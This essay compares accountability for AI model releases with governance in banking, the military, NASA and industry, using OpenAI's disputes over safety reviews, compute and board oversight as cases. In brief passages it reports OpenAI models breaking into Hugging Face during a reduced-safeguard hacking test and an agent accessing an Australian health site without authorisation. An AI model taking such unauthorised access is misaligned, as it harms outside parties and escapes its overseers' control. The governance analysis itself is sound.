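The bank TSB's move to a new computer system closely resembles an AI release with unfinished tests. When TSB moved its customers' accounts in April 2018, many people could not use them properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that TSB had run some of the tests on only one of its two data centres. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that the supplier was ready to run the system.

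Abarca's responsibilities were on record, so regulators did not have to work out which executive should have checked the supplier. But the fine came five years after the failure, and it was tiny compared with the bank's. It is hard to know whether the prospect of such a fine makes other managers insist on better tests.

The evidence on the regime's wider effects is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Those firms were answering their own regulator, and other post-crisis reforms, such as new rules on bonuses, were also changing how bankers behaved. Few senior managers have been fined, which could mean that they became more careful or that cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the government proposed changes intended to halve the regime's burden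 on firms.

The regime gives each important task an owner rather than putting one person in charge of everything. A bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and head of internal audit, for example, have separate responsibilities. The European Code divides the work in a similar way. An AI company could copy this by making one person responsible for the launch date, another for the adequacy of testing and a third for the final approval. It would then need a rule for what happens when the first two disagree.

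Bank regulators can also reject a candidate for a senior job or fine the person who holds it. At an AI company, the named executive answers mainly to the chief executive or the board, and neither the European Code nor California's law lets a regulator fine that executive personally for approving a launch after too little testing.

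## Where the assumption of one accountable decision-maker fails

Naming one executive helps only if that person controls the release. In the military model, a commander has authority over both the mission and the resources for it, receives honest reports, decides at an identifiable moment, and answers for the result. Events at OpenAI since 2022 have contradicted each of these assumptions. Lawsuits and former employees have revealed more about OpenAI's decisions than about its rivals', so the lack of similar stories about other developers is weak evidence that they do better.

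### Two companies and one safety board

OpenAI used to share some of its release decisions with Microsoft, a major investor that also supplied its computing power. Microsoft (2023) described how their joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021, was meant to work. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. Their staff wrote up the risks they found and the tests they ran, and the board examined this material. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product, so a model was supposed to pass two checks.

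In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India, before OpenAI released the model publicly. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that Microsoft did this before the joint board had evaluated the model, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). Campbell did not think GPT-4 posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, because the companies would need a process that people reliably followed once models became more dangerous.

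The NZ Herald reported Microsoft's denial that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had used GPT-4. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose account is at least partly second-hand, said the joint board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

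The joint board could review a model only if someone submitted it. Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it could start a test without the board's permission. OpenAI could object, but the two companies had no common superior to settle the disagreement.

The second dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, testified that Sam Altman had said the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

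Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the same allegation in a 52-page memo to the company's independent directors in 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever said the information had come from Murati, so his memo does not independently corroborate her testimony. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and did not know whether Turbo had gone through the board. Murati's testimony is good evidence of a conversation with Altman, but neither account establishes that Turbo skipped its review.

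Both witnesses testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, so the verdict does not settle what happened to Turbo.

If the rules had required a signed waiver from Kwon explaining why the model could skip the board, Murati could have settled the question by reading it instead of relying on Altman's word.

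### Computing power promised and refused

A person who approves a release also inherits budgets that other people set years earlier. In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team never received anything close to that, six people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. After the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and moved its roughly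 25 remaining members to other work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 5% a year for four years or very little until the last year. Under the second interpretation, OpenAI could have said in 2024 that it still had three years to deliver, although that was hard to defend once it had disbanded the team.

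The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units. The team would get 20 units in all, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company was using 250 units a year by 2026, the team's 5 would be 2% of that year's use. Tech Brew cites the New Yorker's finding that the team actually got around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

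When Leike left, he wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost influence after Altman returned, but another said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's resources depended partly on Sutskever's standing in the company, which would not have shown in any published budget.

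Superalignment did research rather than release tests, so its shortage of computing power does not prove that OpenAI released any particular model with too little testing. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended putting more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. But developers get the methods they lack through research like Superalignment's. An executive deciding on a launch in 2026 can delay it by a month to finish the tests, but cannot make up in that month for three years of missed research into better tests. Even with more computing power, Superalignment might not have produced those methods.

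### Decisions spread over a model's life

A commander can identify the order that started an operation, but the dangerous decision about an AI model may come long before or after its release. Someone had to approve a hacking test with reduced safeguards before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the break-in did not require anyone to approve a release.

The strongest model in use at a company may be one it has never released. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and revealed five days later that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Whoever approved Astra's release had not decided how staff could use the stronger model.

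Developers keep changing their products after release. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it updates a model, to see whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. It also considers every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The second exemption saves work on a report that will soon matter less, but the older model may stay on sale with an outdated report.

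Light checks are sensible for small changes, but the risks add up. Suppose a developer updates a model every month, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that a light check misses. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 22%. Whoever approves each update accepts only its 2% risk, so nobody decides whether the combined risk is acceptable. The developer could ask someone to approve a year's updates as a group, with a limit on their combined risk.

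### What reaches the person at the top

In 2022, OpenAI's directors had formal power to oversee the company but often lacked the information to use it. Helen Toner, then a director, said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

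The directors also got wrong information about safety reviews. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India, which Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about informally after a board meeting. Madhyamam Online reports that nobody had disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, so it is unclear how much Altman knew during that meeting.

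According to Silicon UK, Toner said on a podcast that inaccurate information from Altman had made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well the safety processes were working. Toner had voted to fire Altman and has a reason to defend that vote, but Murati and Zilis described similar problems under oath. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has children with him, but Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, so Murati's testimony is harder to dismiss as hostility.

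Former OpenAI employees had a financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, people leaving the company could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, was embarrassed by it, and would change it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but employees deciding whether to speak could not have known that it wouldn't take theirs.

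In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports Korbak as saying that the company gave only one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had complained that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking the company's intellectual property. The three believe that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first.

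ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI gives a different account. The company said an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It did not describe the breach, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

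Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for its silence, and a company that holds details of working cyberattacks has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. The researchers give specifics about what they heard from managers, but they may not know everything the investigation found. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from outside testing, but the company signed its agreements with METR and three other evaluators the next month.

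The dismissals can make colleagues report less, whichever account is true. A researcher who does not know what the three did wrong can stay safe from dismissal only by telling outsiders less than the rules allow. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* calls those rules a key early test of whether OpenAI can undo the damage. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

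### People outside the company

Military officials who accept a serious equipment hazard need the agreement of someone who represents the users. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had such a representative when OpenAI planned its hacking tests. Australian officials said that an OpenAI agent accessed a government health statistics site without authorisation in June 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An executive can accept a risk to the company's own money or reputation, but it is much less clear what entitles the executive to accept one on behalf of a foreign health service.

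Investors and rivals also limit what the person in charge can choose. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected share listings when OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026. A delay is harder to justify to investors in the months before a listing, and rivals may be ready to launch.

Investors and staff can also overrule a board in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so, but employees rebelled, Microsoft intervened, and executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not come back. Within days the board reinstated him, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. A safety committee that can block a release should expect similar pressure if the release is valuable enough.

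In the EU, a regulator can also overrule a developer's decision to release a model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so the developer still decides first whether to release one.

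The US government has acted under less settled rules. Its June 2026 order about Claude Fable 5, for example, led Anthropic to cut off every customer. OpenAI and Anthropic also go through a voluntary federal review, but Axios reported in August that nobody had published the details. Such a review might catch a dangerous model, but it also makes it less clear who is responsible, because a developer can point to the government's involvement while outsiders cannot find out what the government checked.

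Developers' leaders have increasingly asked someone else to slow the race. They may be sincere, but a New York state legislator told Axios that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company that asks for limits and also helps to write or weaken them still bears some responsibility for the result.

### The problem of many hands

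When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. He preferred to ask what each individual did or failed to do, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have been unable to know or change what happened. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that lets each person in it escape responsibility.

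On this approach, several people could be responsible for the test in India, and none would be less to blame because others were too. Someone at Microsoft started it, and others there may have known that the joint board had not approved it. Members of the board who learned of it later could have objected to the wider release. Anyone at OpenAI who knew and did not tell the directors also contributed.

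According to Kahn, Murati, the technology chief, helped refuse computing power to the safety team. Murati says she was also misled about a safety review. A rule that made the technology chief accountable for everything would have treated these two cases alike, although she controlled the first decision and relied on someone else's honesty in the second.

Thompson's approach is fairer than blaming the chief executive for everything, but it needs records of who knew what and when. It also works mainly after harm has occurred. Thompson later suggested making particular people responsible for an organisation's design, so that they have to fix a bad arrangement before it causes a failure.

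### Military command is divided too

A defender of the military comparison could reply that no real commander makes all the relevant decisions either. In the United States, the armed services recruit, train and equip people, while separate combatant commanders use them in operations. A ship's captain controls neither the training budget nor the number of missions. When USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, some of the sailors on watch were on loan from another ship with a different steering system. The captain was responsible for how they steered, but they were there partly because of the Navy's staffing decisions.

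This reply is largely right, and it makes the difference a matter of degree. But the military divides authority in writing, and a dispute between a service and a commander can go up to the secretary of defense. Departments inside an AI company can similarly take a dispute to the chief executive, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI had no shared chief executive to settle theirs. The military comparison therefore fits departments within one company better than it fits two separate companies.

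Military officers are also more likely to face personal consequences. After the 2017 collisions, the Navy removed the commander of the fleet in the region, and the McCain's captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. This may have been unfair, since many people who kept their jobs had helped set the ships' heavy schedules. An AI company that punished only the executive who signed a release could make the same mistake.

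### Separating standards from the schedule

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its seven crew members. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme's managers controlled its schedule and costs and could also waive its technical requirements. They were under pressure to meet a February 2004 date for work on the International Space Station and had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

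The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, and verify separately that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

This recommendation conflicts with the argument that one person should control an AI model's launch date, testing budget and release, so that someone has to face the trade-off between them. The shuttle's managers did face such a trade-off and gave too much weight to the schedule. The two ideas can be reconciled if one executive chooses between delaying the launch, restricting the release and spending more on testing, while somebody else decides which tests are necessary and whether the developer can skip one.

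NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer, who appointed senior engineers to oversee particular systems. In 2006 it moved much of the authority to its field centres, while keeping it separate from the programmes. That summer, before the launch of the shuttle Discovery, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against flying because more foam might break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

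Discovery flew safely, which does not show that Griffin was right. The technical authority could not stop the launch, but because of it everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk. Under the earlier arrangement, the objections might have gone no further than a programme manager.

An AI developer could give one body the sole power to waive planned safety tests, and fund that body from a budget that product managers do not control. This would protect the testing standard from pressure to meet a launch date. If the budget covered several years, it would also help where other people's earlier decisions had limited testing capacity. However, the body would need good specialists, and each evaluator who joined it would leave one fewer to run tests. It would also have no authority over a partner company unless the developer's contract with that company granted it.

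### Stopping without permission and waiting by default

On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord, and the line stops if the team cannot fix the problem in time. A similar right at an AI developer would let any evaluator or monitoring engineer stop a training run, a test or an update without asking a manager. The right would suit a process with no single decision point because it applies at every stage. OpenAI's Control Room already provides the technical means to do this.

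The obvious drawback is false alarms. If staff wrongly stopped a run once a week and each stop wasted four hours, the developer would lose about 2.4% of the running time. That seems modest for training runs, but cutting off customers for four hours a week would be much more disruptive. The developer could let anyone stop internal work but require two people to agree before suspending a public product.

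A right to stop work also helps only if people use it. In April 2010, every worker on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop work. The crew accepted a harmless explanation for a worrying pressure test and carried on, and the well blew out hours later, killing 11 people. The dismissals at OpenAI might also make engineers worry about using such a right. The developer should review false alarms to improve the monitors, and promise in writing not to punish people who stop work in good faith.

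Under a default of no release, a model stays unreleased until its review is finished, even if the launch date passes, and nobody needs the courage to stop the launch. This would remove the ambiguity over GPT-4 Turbo, because a missing approval would mean no launch, regardless of what anyone said about the lawyers. However, slow reviewers could then block a release, which a developer can limit by sending late cases to the board. The default should also exempt updates that only tighten safeguards, since delaying them could leave users exposed.

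If the default had existed only in OpenAI's rules, it would not have stopped the test in India, because Microsoft already had the model. A developer that shares a model also needs a technical control, such as withholding the access keys until the review is complete.

### Reporting to the board and speaking outside

A month after Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI published guidelines that allowed its board to hold back a model the company's leaders considered safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). This power is of little use if directors learn about launches only after they happen. Before each release, the head of testing could give the board a list of the planned tests that staff did not finish, without going through executives who might leave out bad news.

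Sutskever's memo shows how badly reporting concerns directly can go when there is no regular procedure for it. He sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The memo relied heavily on screenshots from Murati, and Sutskever did not check several of its claims with the people involved. He later called the process that led to Altman's removal "rushed" and the board inexperienced. Asked about relying on second-hand knowledge, he said such knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

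Directors therefore need staff who can investigate a report, and enough technical knowledge to understand it. They also need to hear the executives' side. After Altman's return, a board committee hired a law firm to investigate, but Tech Brew notes that the investigation produced no written report, so future directors who want to learn from it have little to read. Regular reports would take up the testing team's time and might harm its relations with executives, though probably less than a secret memo would.

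If the board does not act, an employee may want to go outside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

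That burden of proof would help in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where only the company knows its reasons. But METR is not on the act's list of recipients, so a researcher who tells METR too much may have no protection under the act. Adding every safety organisation to the list would be risky, because some could not keep the details of a cyberattack or a pathogen secret. A developer could instead name the evaluators its staff may speak to and specify in writing what staff can share without asking. The developer would give up some control over its secrets and could no longer dismiss someone for a conversation its own rules allowed.
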